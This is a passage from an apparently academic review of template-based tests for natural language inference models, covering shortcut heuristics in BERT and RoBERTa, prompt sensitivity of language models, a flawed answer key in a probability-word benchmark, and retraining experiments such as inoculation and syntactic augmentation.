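BERT's real results on this kind of template, 99.5% and 4.7%, are close to the imagined ones. Its 84.5% accuracy on MNLI rules out a strong preference for entailment on all inputs. BERT may still be relying on word overlap, or on a narrower rule that links each name to every profession in the premise.

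A model that scores 100% on both classes can't be giving one answer to everything or following the word-overlap rule, which predicts the same label for both. It could still be using a different shortcut. If the man's profession always came first in the premise and the hypothesis were always about the man, a model could score 100% on both classes by answering "entailment" whenever the hypothesis names the first profession, without linking "he" to Ricardo. CheckListNLI's published examples vary the order, which rules out this shortcut. RoBERTa's scores of 97.7% and 92.6% are therefore reasonably good evidence that it can match these pronouns to gendered names, though not that it can resolve pronouns in general.

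A perfect score on a single class is much weaker evidence than perfect scores on a pair of classes. All six models that Fu and Frank fine-tuned scored about 100% on one of their tests. Verbs like "hopes" never led to entailment in either the training data or the test, so the models could have scored this well just by associating those verbs with non-entailment.

In a companion test, the models saw verbs like "realizes" only in entailed pairs during training, then had to judge pairs such as "He realizes a woman is smiling" and "A man is smiling." A rule based on the verb would now give the wrong answer every time, and the models did much worse. Fu and Frank attribute the perfect score on the first test to superficial cues. Without the companion test, readers could easily have taken that score as evidence that the models could combine inferences.

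### Scores at chance and below it

A score of 33% on three balanced labels can come from guessing, from giving every item the same label, or from a rule that happens to be right a third of the time. A score of 0% on a class of 200 items rules out guessing, because a model that chose each label independently with equal probability would have a (2/3)²⁰⁰ chance, or about 6 × 10⁻³⁶, of missing them all.

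But a model that always gives one label will also score 0% on classes with other labels. If matched classes are combined so that every available label is correct for an equal share of the items, a constant answer scores at chance. A score well below chance then means that the model's answers depend on something related to the correct label, but in the wrong direction. This is a more specific finding than a score at chance. The inference fails if the model can choose a label that is never correct. For example, RoBERTa's score of almost zero on both classes about turning around may only mean that it answered neutral.

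Models that behave in opposite ways can both score near chance. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, Min, Yang and Wein (2025) fine-tuned BERT on MNLI with and without an Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR), a graph of who did what to whom. They tested the models on HANS and averaged the results over ten runs.

| Model's input | Accuracy on HANS | Share of items answered entailment |
|---|---|---|
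| Sentences only | 52% | 94.7% |
| Sentences and AMR written out as text | 47% | 13.4% |
| Sentences and AMR encoded as a graph | 49% | 13.1% |
| AMR only | 51% | 98.3% |

Half of the HANS items are entailed, so two equations recover the results for each label. If a is the accuracy and e is the share of entailment answers, then

entailment answers on entailed items = e + a − ½

entailment answers on non-entailed items = e − a + ½

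The sentence-only model got about 97% of the entailed items right but only 7% of the others. The model that also received the written-out AMR got about 10% of the entailed items right and 84% of the others. Their overall accuracies differ by five points, but they mostly fail on opposite classes.

Both models scored 83% or 84% on MNLI, so neither gives one answer to everything. Min and colleagues attribute the preference for entailment to word overlap, but they couldn't identify the cause of the opposite preference. When they removed the sentences from the input and left only the AMR, the share of entailment answers from the model trained on both rose from 13% to 85%. The tendency to reject entailment therefore depends on the sentences being present.

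### CheckListNLI as a whole

Models don't give a uniform answer to many template classes. CheckListNLI is a useful source of such cases because it covers 17 abilities with 194 templates. Most templates generated 1,000 items each, and the few that required outside knowledge generated 100 each, for a total of about 184,000. Two annotators labelled five items from each template (kappa = 0.81), so they could have missed a few bad slot words.

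| Model | MNLI | CheckListNLI |
|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 82.2% | 54.6% |
| BERT | 84.5% | 59.4% |
| RoBERTa | 90.2% | 68.2% |

These models date from 2018 and 2019, so the scores are historical. The averages also combine very different results. The next table shows some of the abilities.

| Ability | Templates | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 8 | 96% | 100% |
| Presupposition (what a sentence takes for granted) | 17 | 93% | 99% |
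| Cause and effect | 6 | 70% | 93% |
| Negation | 7 | 67% | 67% |
| Time | 24 | 47% | 61% |
| Numbers | 12 | 31% | 53% |
| Space | 8 | 53% | 36% |
| Implicature | 19 | 30% | 35% |

RoBERTa had a higher average than BERT but did worse on space. The implicature scores are hard to interpret because many of those templates have a second reasonable label. The duplicated templates with conflicting labels also make a perfect overall score impossible.

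RoBERTa's results were more uniform within templates. It scored between 20% and 80% on 28 of the 194 templates, compared with 58 for BERT and 52 for DistilBERT, and was either mostly right or mostly wrong on the other 166. More consistent answers within a template aren't necessarily more correct. A version of RoBERTa trained on ANLI and other data had even fewer templates in the middle range, but its average score was only 2.9 points higher.

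In *LoNLI*, Tarunesh, Aditya and Choudhury (2021) expanded the collection to 363 templates and 363,000 items. They report the same average scores as before, so the larger set doesn't provide an independent check on those scores. They also note that the larger set has relatively few neutral items, because such items are hard to generate automatically. A model that rarely answers neutral therefore loses little accuracy on this set.

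### Finding the word behind the errors

A middling score can look like guessing even when the model gives nearly the same answer every time a particular word appears. In one CheckListNLI template, the premise is "Emily is poor. Nancy is poorer" and the hypothesis is "Nancy is poorer than Emily". Other examples use different names and adjectives. BERT scored 56.3% overall, but with male names its accuracy was 0% for "big", 16% for "sweet", 99% for "tiny" and 100% for "creepy". The results with female names were nearly the same.

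Another template has the premise "{Name 1}, but not {Name 2}, is a {profession}" and the hypothesis "{Name 2} is a {profession}", which is a contradiction. The researchers tested BERT on 100 items for each combination of profession and gender. These are six of the 16 professions.

| Profession | Male names | Female names |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 0% | 1% |
| Politician | 2% | 35% |
| Accountant | 12% | 35% |
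| Singer | 49% | 77% |
| Doctor | 80% | 77% |
| Professor | 92% | 83% |

With 100 items, the standard error is at most 5 points, so chance can't explain the gap between engineers and professors.

To find out which slot matters most, a designer can calculate how much of the variation in correct and incorrect answers each slot explains:

share explained by a slot = (variance of the accuracies for its words) / [a(1 − a)]

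Here a is the overall accuracy, and each word has the same number of items. Over all 16 professions, a is 28.9%, so the denominator is 0.205. The variance of the profession accuracies is 0.077, which gives 37%. The same calculation for gender gives about 1%. (For male dancers this uses 9%, the figure in the paper's text, because the 0.9 in its table appears to be a misprint.)

Profession and gender, including their interaction, explain about 40% of the variation in BERT's answers. BERT always gives the same answer to the same item, so the remaining 60% must depend on the particular names. Profession is the most important factor the researchers measured, but it doesn't determine the answer by itself.

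The researchers also fitted a regression across all the templates to predict accuracy from the slot types and common words in each. Slots for years had a strongly negative coefficient. This helps in deciding where to look, but it can't show that years cause errors, because the year slots appear in templates about comparing dates of birth. Any other difficulty with those templates would produce the same coefficient.

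The more direct test is to replace only the suspected word in an item. If "engineer" drives the errors, replacing it with "professor" should correct many of the answers, and the reverse substitution should make correct answers wrong. The designer should confirm the effect on names not used to find it, since the most extreme word in a long list will look somewhat worse than it is.

BERT might score 92% on the original class because it handles "but not" better in sentences about professors, or just because it is more inclined to answer contradiction when it sees "professor". The matched class tests which explanation is right by changing the hypothesis to "{Name 1} is a professor", which makes entailment the correct label. If BERT still answers contradiction, its 92% on the original class came from the word "professor".

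The adjective template may be an example of this. BERT scored 56.3% on the entailment class and 45.9% on the matched class, where the hypothesis reverses the comparison. These add up to 102%, and we would expect about 100% if BERT gave each adjective the same label in both classes, entailment for some adjectives and contradiction for others. But guessing between the two labels would also give about 100%, so the total alone can't prove this. Accuracies for each adjective in the matched class would show which explanation is right.

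### Whether people can predict the answers

*Trusting RoBERTa over BERT* also tested whether knowing about a model's behaviour helps people predict its answers. In a pilot study, four computer science students saw a model's accuracy on various templates and tried to guess the accuracy range for new ones. Their guesses were close to random. The researchers attribute this partly to BERT's inconsistency within templates, which makes average accuracy a poor guide.

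The main study used ten people who had competed in the International Linguistics Olympiad. They saw 125 items from 25 templates and predicted which label the model would choose. To help, the researchers showed them similar items with the model's answers and highlighted the words that seemed to have influenced the model most.

Participants correctly predicted an average of 58.7 of BERT's 125 answers when the similar items came from MNLI, and 61.4 when they came from CheckListNLI. The gain is small compared with the spread between participants, which was 6.8 in both cases. The researchers report that prediction accuracy was 12.5% higher for RoBERTa than for BERT, and conclude that RoBERTa is more predictable.

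Part of that difference may simply be due to RoBERTa's higher accuracy. Across all of CheckListNLI, someone who ignored the examples and always chose the correct label would predict RoBERTa's answer 68.2% of the time and BERT's 59.4%. A fairer comparison would use only items that the model got wrong, where participants would have to anticipate the error.

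## Template tests on prompted language models

Unlike a fine-tuned encoder, a prompted language model needs an instruction with each item, and sometimes worked examples. Its error rate on a template class therefore measures the model with a particular prompt, and a different prompt can change the rate on the same items.

### How the prompt changes the answers

In *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior*, Kim, Choi and colleagues gave three small models the same SNLI items with four different instructions. One was neutral in tone, and the other three drew attention to support, conflict and missing information, respectively. The table shows the share of contradictions that each model labelled correctly and the share of all items whose label changed with the instruction.

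| Model | Neutral wording | Stress on support | Stress on conflict | Stress on missing information | Items with a changed label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 29% | 8% | 45% | 7% | 57% |
| Qwen3-4B | 81% | 69% | 97% | 54% | 24% |
| Mistral-7B | 19% | 5% | 45% | 1% | 35% |

On a template class of contradictions like these, Mistral-7B would have an error rate of 99% with a neutral instruction and 55% with one that stresses conflict. Stressing conflict hardly changed its accuracy on the other two labels, so the model apparently had some ability to recognise contradictions that did not show with the neutral wording. Larger models may be less sensitive to wording, but a designer can only find out by trying several instructions.

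Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis (2026), in *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?*, tested five models with 3 to 9 billion parameters on MNLI and two other datasets. With a single example in the prompt, most models' accuracy depended on that example's label, and entailment examples worked best. A few examples that covered all the labels did about as well as a larger number.

Examples in the prompt can also lower accuracy. Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2026), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, asked 14 models whether the conclusions of 160 syllogisms followed. Average accuracy was 82.7% without examples and 79.1% with four. In 786 cases a model was right only without the examples, and in 546 it was right only with them, so error rates for single classes could change more than the average does.

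The words in a template's slots can affect how often a model gives no usable answer. DeepSeek-R1 7B, one of the models tested in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, failed to answer yes or no on 46% of the items with Indian names and 87% of those with Japanese names. When it did answer, its accuracy was between 51% and 57% for every group of names, so the names mainly affected whether it answered.

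### Language models on HANS

In 2024 Madaan and colleagues tested six Llama and Mistral base models on HANS and four other datasets. Base models are trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. The prompt listed the possible labels as lettered options, and the letter to which the model gave the highest probability counted as its answer. Without examples in the prompt, the models did poorly on HANS. Adding one example helped a lot, but adding more than three or four helped little further.

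The lettered options may account for some of the early weakness. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis asked two newer base models, OLMo 3 7B and 32B, for the label itself, and measured about 89% on MNLI without examples after correcting for answer bias. This only suggests that the options mattered, since the models and the scoring also differ. The Llama and Mistral models may also have learned more than the answer format from the examples. Madaan and colleagues drew the examples at random from development or training data, so those for HANS presumably resembled the sentences the models had to judge.

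In 2025, Min and colleagues measured 82% accuracy for GPT-4o on HANS without examples in the prompt. They cite 75% for the older ChatGPT-3.5. Half of the HANS items are entailed, so a model with overall accuracy a must get at least 2a − 1 of the non-entailed items right. For GPT-4o this is 64%, whereas the BERT model in the same study got only about 7% of them right. GPT-4o therefore doesn't answer "entailment" whenever the words overlap. But it could still reach 82% while failing every item in five of the 15 non-entailed templates, and only scores for each template can rule that out.

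A higher HANS score doesn't necessarily mean better inference. When Min and colleagues added graphs of who did what to whom to GPT-4o's prompt, its accuracy rose to 87% on HANS but fell from 91% to 75% on MNLI. They found that the graphs exaggerate small differences between sentences and make the model more likely to answer "non-entailment". That helps on HANS, where the difficult items are non-entailed.

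Researchers still publish more detailed results for encoders than for prompted models. *UNMASK* (2026) reports that BERT, averaged over three training runs, got 9.5% of the non-entailed overlap items right, 1.4% of the subsequence items and 5.3% of the constituent items. Detailed scores for prompted models come mostly from newer template sets, such as Ma and Miyao's items about unfinished actions and the July 2026 benchmark of probability words.

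### A benchmark of probability words

*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* tests whether language models can tell what follows from sentences with words like "probably", "might" and "must". It has 15 templates for 13 kinds of inference, because two of the kinds have two wordings each. The table gives the average accuracy of all 29 models on each kind. A and B stand for statements such as "Savir will be at the party".

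| Premise | Conclusion | Does it follow? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probably A | A might be true | Yes | 74% |
| It must be that A | Probably A | Yes | 63% |
| Probably A | It is not probable that A is false | Yes | 58% |
| Probably both A and B | Probably A | Yes | 70% |
| Probably A | Probably A or B | Yes | 57% |
| If A then B; probably A | Probably B | Yes | 70% |
| If A then B; probably not B | Probably not A | Yes | 55% |
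| If A then B | B is at least as likely as A | Yes | 54% |
| B is at least as likely as A; probably A | Probably B | Yes | 67% |
| B is at least as likely as A; A is at least as likely as not | B is at least as likely as not | Yes | 60% |
| Probably A; probably B | Probably both A and B | No | 43% |
| A might be true | Probably A | No | 45% |
| Probably A | Certainly A | No | 68% |

The researchers combined these templates with different names, five activities and several ways of asking the question to make 14,320 prompts. Each question has an affirmative version, such as "Is it true that…?", and a negated version with the opposite answer, such as "Is it false that…?". Yes and No are therefore each correct for some valid inferences and some invalid ones. Each model answered each prompt once. The researchers switched reasoning off where they could and set it to the lowest level for the two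 GPT-oss models, so the results describe answers given with little or no reasoning.

Only 9 of the 29 models had a competence floor (the lower of the accuracies where Yes is right and where No is right) above 0.5, the level expected from guessing. These are four of the models:

| Model | Valid, affirmative (Yes) | Valid, negated (No) | Invalid, affirmative (No) | Invalid, negated (Yes) | Overall accuracy | Floor |
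|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 98% | 76% | 98% | 37% | 81.8% | 0.675 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 64% | 65% | 49% | 75.1% | 0.642 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 89% | 76% | 87% | 25% | 75.6% | 0.570 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 99.7% | 16% | 3% | 88% | 54.8% | 0.095 |

Qwen3 0.6B gets 54.8% of the questions right by answering yes to nearly all of them. In three of the four model families that came in several sizes, larger models tended to have less answer bias, though the bias didn't fall with every increase in size in any of them.

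The researchers also compared answer bias with sensitivity to negation, the drop in accuracy from affirmative to negated questions. The average size of the bias varied less between templates (a standard deviation of 0.056, compared with 0.126 for negation), and they conclude that each model's bias persists across templates. But the average size doesn't show which answer the models favoured. On the step from "probably" to "might", 28 of the 29 models leaned towards Yes, but only 13 did on the step from two probable events to their combination. At least 15 models must therefore lean towards Yes on one template and No on the other, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed preference for one word.

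### A problem in the answer key

Even the strongest models did badly on invalid inferences with negated questions, partly because of the answer key. This problem isn't discussed in the benchmark's paper, so the analysis that follows is separate from it, though it uses the paper's published figures.

For the premise "Savir might be at the party" and the question "Is it false that it is probable…?", the answer key has Yes, which treats the pair as a contradiction. In NLI terms the pair is neutral, because the premise leaves open whether Savir's coming is probable. A careful reader who has to choose between Yes and No could well choose No, since the premise doesn't make the statement false. The affirmative question is less of a problem because No can reasonably mean "that hasn't been established".

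The flaw affects three of the five question forms. The other two, "Is it invalid to conclude that…?" and "Does it not follow that…?", ask about the inference itself, so Yes is correct. A model that made no logical errors and answered No whenever the premise left a statement open would be marked right on the invalid, negated questions in only two of the five forms, or 40%. Its accuracy where the expected answer is Yes would be (100% + 40%) / 2, so its floor would be 0.70. The best floor in the study is 0.675, so the small margin by which strong models beat 0.5 is weak evidence of poor reasoning.

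The paper's results by question form allow a partial check, though the table combines affirmative and negated questions. Invalid inferences make up 4 of the 15 templates, and half of their questions are negated, so the flaw should lower this imaginary model's accuracy by 2/15, or about 13 points, in each affected form.

| Negated version of the question | Expected | Gemma 4 31B | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-oss 120B |
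|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it false that…? | 87% | 85% | 83% | 82% | 85% |
| Is it incorrect that…? | 87% | 87% | 82% | 80% | 79% |
| Is it not probable that…? | 87% | 88% | 78% | 74% | 82% |
| Is it invalid to conclude that…? | 100% | 100% | 84% | 88% | 63% |
| Does it not follow that…? | 100% | 50% | 51% | 50% | 53% |

Gemma 4 31B's scores are close to the expected ones in the first four rows, so the key probably explains most of its errors there. The match is looser for the Claude models, and GPT-oss 120B had trouble with the word "invalid" that the key can't explain. The accuracies by template also fit this explanation. In ordinary conversation, "probably" suggests "not certainly", so Yes is a natural answer to "Is it false that it is certain…?". Models did much better on that template than on the other two invalid inferences.

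The result in the last row has another cause. In English, "Does it not follow that…?" often invites agreement, so "yes" usually means that it does follow. A model that treats the question this way, or ignores "not", gets nearly all of the negated versions wrong. The researchers recognised this ambiguity and tested it with two extra forms. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 78.5% when the negation was in the adjective ("incorrect", "invalid") and 17.5% with "not correct" and "not valid". If "yes" to "Is it not correct that…?" means "it is correct", that 17.5% becomes 82.5%. The ambiguity can't be the full explanation, because the same models mostly took "Is it not probable that…?" literally.

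### What remains without the doubtful questions

Using only the affirmative questions avoids both problems. The table lists every model that passes 0.5 on either version of the floor.

| Model | Floor, all questions | Floor, affirmative only |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.675 | 0.977 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.570 | 0.870 |
| GPT-oss 20B | 0.586 | 0.815 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.594 | 0.813 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.614 | 0.735 |
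| GPT-oss 120B | 0.526 | 0.727 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.591 | 0.712 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.455 | 0.671 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.473 | 0.652 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.642 | 0.648 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.518 | 0.449 |

The paper reports that 10 of 29 models pass on affirmative questions and that the two floors have a correlation of 0.90. It offers this as evidence that negation doesn't cause the answer bias. Despite the high correlation, some models change rank considerably. Claude Opus 4.7 moves from seventh place to second, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from second to tenth.

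The finding that most models fail still holds, since 19 of the 29 score below 0.5 on affirmative questions. Yes is the right answer to these questions only when the inference is valid, so they can't distinguish a preference for the word "yes" from a habit of accepting conclusions. The valid templates can, because the answer key for their negated questions is sound, except for the ambiguity of "not". On those templates alone, 17 models score below 0.5 on one of the two answers. Qwen3 0.6B is one of them, so its preference for the word "yes" is real.

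Gemma 4 31B is almost perfect on affirmative questions and Claude Opus 4.7 gets at least 87% of each kind right, which contradicts the claim that state-of-the-art models can't make these inferences. Some strong models do have weaknesses. Given the premise that two people will probably both be at the party, GPT-5.4-mini correctly answered Yes only 23% of the time when asked whether the first person will probably be there, compared with 66% for the second.

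Another apparent weakness may be a labelling problem. Two templates test the inference that if two events are each probable, their combination is probable too. One describes two people at one activity, and the other describes one person who will probably attend an event and probably give a presentation. Qwen3 14B rejected the inference 100% of the time with the first template and 4% with the second, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected it 96% and 56% of the time. The paper treats the two templates as logically the same, but if the presentation is part of the event, whoever gives it also attends, so the combination is exactly as probable as the presentation. Many readers would correctly accept the inference in that case. Dropping the presentation template would raise Claude Sonnet 4.6's rejection of invalid inferences only slightly, from 65% to about 68%.

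### Sentences without nouns

A prompted model can also give the same answer to nearly every item because the input is strange. The best evidence comes from a November 2026 study by Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, which uses no templates. They damaged items from existing datasets, for example by deleting every noun, and measured how much of their ability eight language models kept. The table shows the share of items that received each model's most common answer. RTE is a small entailment dataset with two labels.

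| Model | Dataset | Intact | Without nouns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Glimmer 30B | MNLI | 63% | 96% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | RTE | 64% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | MNLI | 52% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | RTE | 59% | 93% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | RTE | 51% | 90% |
| OLMo 3 32B | MNLI | 38% | 44% |

To compare models, they calculated the retained share of above-chance performance:

retained share = (accuracy on damaged items − chance) / (accuracy on intact items − chance)

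DeepSeek-V4-Pro retains 22% on MNLI by raw accuracy, and 49% after centring its scores, which removes a constant preference for one label. Raw accuracy therefore seems to miss more than half of what the model retained. Template sets with odd or clumsy sentences will probably show a similar effect, and designers can check for it by running equally odd items with other correct labels.

Every language model that answered directly retained much more on MNLI (36% to 70%) than on ANLI (14% to 29%), whose writers had to fool strong models. One possible reason is that the models memorised MNLI examples, which have been online for years and may be in their training data.

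The evidence points away from memorisation. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched for 13-word sequences from the datasets in the public training data of an earlier OLMo model. They found 72% of the premises from ANLI's first round, the less robust dataset, but only 21% of MNLI's. They also compared items whose premises they had found with the rest. Only 7 of the 80 comparisons showed a reliable difference, some in each direction, and chance alone would produce about 4.

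For a more direct test, they made 368 new items using premises from Wikipedia pages written after 1 September 2026, which none of the models can have seen. Two other language models wrote most of the hypotheses, either in MNLI's style or without its best-known cues, and volunteers checked the labels. The table shows the range of retained shares.

| Words left in the sentences | MNLI style (168 items) | Without the cues (148 items) |
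|---|---|---|
| Everything except nouns | 50–75% | 37–57% |
| Only nouns and verbs | 42–59% | 62–74% |

Every model retained more of its accuracy on the MNLI-style items when only the nouns were removed. When only nouns and verbs were kept, which removes cue words such as "not" and "never", the order reversed for all seven models tested. Because the items are new, memorisation can't explain this pattern, but shortcuts can. The exact percentages are uncertain because the two styles differ in length and most items had only one annotator. The models that companies host themselves may still have memorised the original MNLI, since their training data are secret. All eight models scored at least 93% on the intact items without cues, so they can draw these inferences when the shortcuts are missing.

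There is less evidence about HANS. Madaan and colleagues found almost no eight-word overlap between its items and the training data of two Llama-style models that they trained themselves. Other models may have been trained on it, since it has been public since 2019. A designer can generate new items by putting different words into a template, though a model may still have learned the pattern.

### Models that reason before answering

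Most of these results come from models that had to answer without reasoning first. The exception in the noun study is Grok 4.7, which can't run without reasoning. It retained 43% on MNLI and 38% on ANLI, a much smaller gap than any other model's. This result may not be typical, because it comes from one model tested on 400 items per dataset and scored without centring.

Poddar and colleagues included several models that can reason before answering. Their syllogisms resemble a template set because each of the 40 originals has a version with nonsense words, one with the premises reversed, and one with both changes. Their precision and recall figures imply the following accuracies for valid and invalid syllogisms.

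| Model | Valid | Invalid | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99% | 100% | 99.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99% | 100% | 99.5% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B Instruct | 89% | 71% | 79.4% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking | 43% | 99.7% | 72.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 93% | 46% | 68.4% |

Although the Thinking version of Qwen3-Next is the one trained to reason, it did worse overall because it rejected most valid conclusions. The scoring may be partly responsible. When the researchers sampled several answers, they counted a tie as "invalid", and their published procedure would also return "invalid" if none of the replies contained a readable answer. A model that reached its length limit while still reasoning would then seem to reject every conclusion.

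Asking the models to think step by step made almost no difference, with 389 answers right only without that instruction and 374 right only with it. But the prompt still required a reply of exactly one word, so models without a separate reasoning stage could not write out any steps. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about whether reasoning helps.

None of these studies tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, the strongest public models in December 2026. The newest Claude models they tested, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, appear only in the probability benchmark, which measured their direct answers.

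## What retraining on template examples shows about the cause

A model may fail a template class because its training data had too few sentences of that kind, or because it cannot learn the pattern from any amount of data. The test may also be unfair because the training data did not determine the right answer. These three causes can produce the same error rate, so to distinguish them, researchers train the model on some examples of the failing kind and test it again.

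### Inoculation by fine-tuning

In *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019) proposed a widely used version of this test. They take a model trained on a standard dataset such as MNLI, train it further on a small number of items from a challenge set (a test set on which it does badly), and then measure its accuracy on unseen items from both datasets.

| Accuracy on the challenge set | Accuracy on the original test | Interpretation |
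|---|---|---|
| Rises to about the original level | Stays high | The original training data lacked variety |
| Stays low | Stays high | The model has a weakness that a little exposure doesn't fix |
| Rises or stays low | Falls | The two sets conflict, for example in their label frequencies or cues |

Liu and colleagues retrained two models that predate BERT, ESIM and the Decomposable Attention model (DA), on examples from five of the stress tests by Naik and colleagues. For the tests that add "and true is true" or "and false is not true" to the end of the hypothesis, retraining on 100 examples closed more than 90% of the gap between ESIM's accuracy on the stress test and on MNLI, without hurting its MNLI accuracy. Since 100 examples is less than 0.03% of the size of MNLI's training set, ESIM probably failed because the training data lacked examples that were easy to add.

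Neither model improved much on misspelled words or on long premises. Liu and colleagues call this kind of result a fundamental weakness of the model, but the weakness may be limited to models of that generation, since RoBERTa, trained on more data, later lost little accuracy on either test.

The number test gave the third outcome. ESIM closed the whole gap after 100 examples, but its MNLI accuracy fell substantially. It is unlikely to have learned arithmetic from so few items. Liu and colleagues found that three rules label 6,233 of the 7,596 items correctly, or 82%:

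- If neither sentence contains "more than" or "less than", answer contradiction.
- If the hypothesis contains one of these phrases, answer neutral.
- If only the premise contains one, answer entailment.

A model that learned these rules would do well on the number test but make new mistakes on ordinary sentences. Stronger models can show the same trade-off. In *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021), training RoBERTa-large on 100 to 300 altered examples improved its results on altered items about tables but lowered its accuracy on the originals.

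Inoculation is uninformative if nearly all the added items have one label, because the model can just learn to give that label. In a single template class, every item has the same label, so designers should retrain on matched classes. Training settings also matter. Liu and colleagues reported results at the learning rate that worked best on the challenge set, which may have made the losses on MNLI look larger than necessary.

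### Semantic fragments

In *Probing Natural Language Inference Models through Semantic Fragments*, Richardson, Hu and colleagues (2019) trained each model with many settings and kept the version with the best average accuracy across the old and new tasks, a method they call lossless inoculation.

A semantic fragment is a small part of English in which formal rules determine the label of each sentence pair. For example, "Dave has only visited Israel" entails "Dave didn't visit Russia", contradicts "Dave didn't visit Israel" and is neutral towards "Bill didn't visit Israel". Six of the eight fragments cover negation, "and", quantifiers, counting, conditionals and comparatives, and the other two cover monotonicity. Each of the first six has 3,000 training items and 1,000 test items, and the two sets use different names of people and places.

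Before retraining, the NLI models scored between 42% and 47% on the logic fragments and between 48% and 63% on monotonicity. The table shows their accuracy afterwards.

| Model | Logic fragments | Monotonicity | Change on MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 98.0% | 97.8% | −1.3 points |
| ESIM | 86.4% | 96.5% | −5.9 points |
| DA | 71.7% | 93.5% | −6.7 points |

BERT's result fits the first outcome, so its low scores before retraining don't show that it was incapable of these inferences. But its training and test items came from the same templates, and DA scored 93.5% on monotonicity even though it ignores word order. Nearly all of those items must therefore be solvable without word order, and BERT may have solved them in a similar way. Richardson and colleagues also trained models on the fragments alone, and these models mastered most of the fragments but scored below chance on ordinary NLI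 benchmarks.

### Adding HANS-like items to MNLI

McCoy and colleagues retrained their four models on MNLI plus 30,000 new items, about 8% of the size of MNLI, made from the 30 HANS templates. None of the new items appears in HANS. All four models then scored at least 92% on each group of entailed items. The table lists the remaining results.

| Model | Not entailed: overlap | Not entailed: subsequence | Not entailed: constituent | MNLI before and after |
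|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 26% | 74% | 100% | 72.4% → 66.0% |
| ESIM | 100% | 100% | 100% | 77.3% → 77.6% |
| SPINN | 90% | 100% | 100% | 67.0% → 63.9% |
| BERT | 100% | 100% | 100% | 84.1% → 84.4% |

Before retraining, DA and ESIM both scored 1% on the non-entailed overlap items, but for different reasons. DA can't distinguish "The managers helped the senators" from "The senators helped the managers", and more training data can't change that. ESIM can distinguish them but had not learned to do so from MNLI.

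DA's 100% on the constituent items also shows that a model can label them correctly without using word order. A single word such as "or", "unless" or "probably" is enough to identify the label, so the other models' perfect scores on these items are weak evidence that they learned any grammar.

### Leaving templates out of the training data

A model could reach 100% by memorising the 30 templates. McCoy and colleagues therefore ran five more experiments, each leaving six templates out of the added data and testing the models on those six. The table compares BERT trained on MNLI alone with BERT trained on MNLI plus the other 24 templates.

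| Construction left out | Not entailed: before → after | Entailed: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase (overlap group) | 25% → 97% | 100% → 100% |
| Relative clause (overlap group) | 18% → 84% | 99% → 100% |
| Adverb ("probably", "certainly") | 8% → 84% | 100% → 96% |
| Clause after a verb ("said that", "remembered that") | 22% → 98% | 99% → 43% |
| Clause under "unless", "because" and similar words | 50% → 100% | 100% → 3% |
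| Main clause beside such words | 0% → 17% | 100% → 97% |
| Passive | 0% → 0% | 100% → 0% |

In the first three rows, BERT applied what it had learned from other constructions and lost little or nothing on the entailed items. It also went from 0% to 100% on subject-object swaps. These results are hard to explain as memorisation of templates. But on clauses introduced by "unless" and "because", BERT went from accepting too many hypotheses to rejecting nearly all of them, and its average accuracy fell from 75% to about 52%.

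The passives differ from the other rows because the added data always included one of the two versions, entailed or non-entailed. BERT then got every passive of the other version wrong, apparently because it had learned to give all passives the label they had in the added data. Retraining replaced one shortcut with another, since BERT had scored 100% on entailed passives beforehand.

Each figure comes from one training run, and scores on some of these templates vary by tens of points between runs, so the smaller changes may not be repeatable.

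McCoy and colleagues also tested BERT on comparative sentences from Dasgupta and colleagues, which use a construction and vocabulary that HANS lacks. Adding all 30 kinds of HANS item to the training data raised accuracy on short non-entailed comparatives from 28% to 73%, but on long ones only from 26% to 33%. Accuracy on entailed comparatives stayed at 100%. McCoy and colleagues suspect that the short sentences benefited more because most HANS sentences are short.

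### Teaching BERT with swapped sentences

In *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020) asked whether far fewer examples of a single construction would be enough. They wanted to separate two explanations of BERT's failure on HANS. Under the missed connection hypothesis, BERT learned the relevant grammar in pretraining, but MNLI gives it little reason to use that knowledge. Under the representational inadequacy hypothesis, BERT lacks the knowledge. If the missed connection hypothesis is right, a few examples of one construction should also improve performance on others.

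Min et al. (2020) took sentences from MNLI and swapped subject and object to make new training pairs. For example, "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" is paired with "16 El Grecos contain this small collection" and labeled non-entailment. They added 101, 405 or 1,215 such pairs to MNLI and trained BERT 15 times with each amount. Accuracy on the non-entailed HANS items whose hypotheses use only words from the premise rose from 28% to 46%, 71% and 73% respectively, while MNLI accuracy stayed at 84%. Adding sentences with shuffled words and random labels did not help.

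The next table shows the results for individual HANS templates with 1,215 added pairs.

| Construction | Not entailed: before → after | Entailed: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Subject-object swap | 19% → 100% | No such template |
| Prepositional phrase | 41% → 89% | 100% → 86% |
| Relative clause | 33% → 83% | 99% → 89% |
| Conjunction | 45% → 81% | 83% → 66% |
| Passive | 1% → 13% | 100% → 67% |

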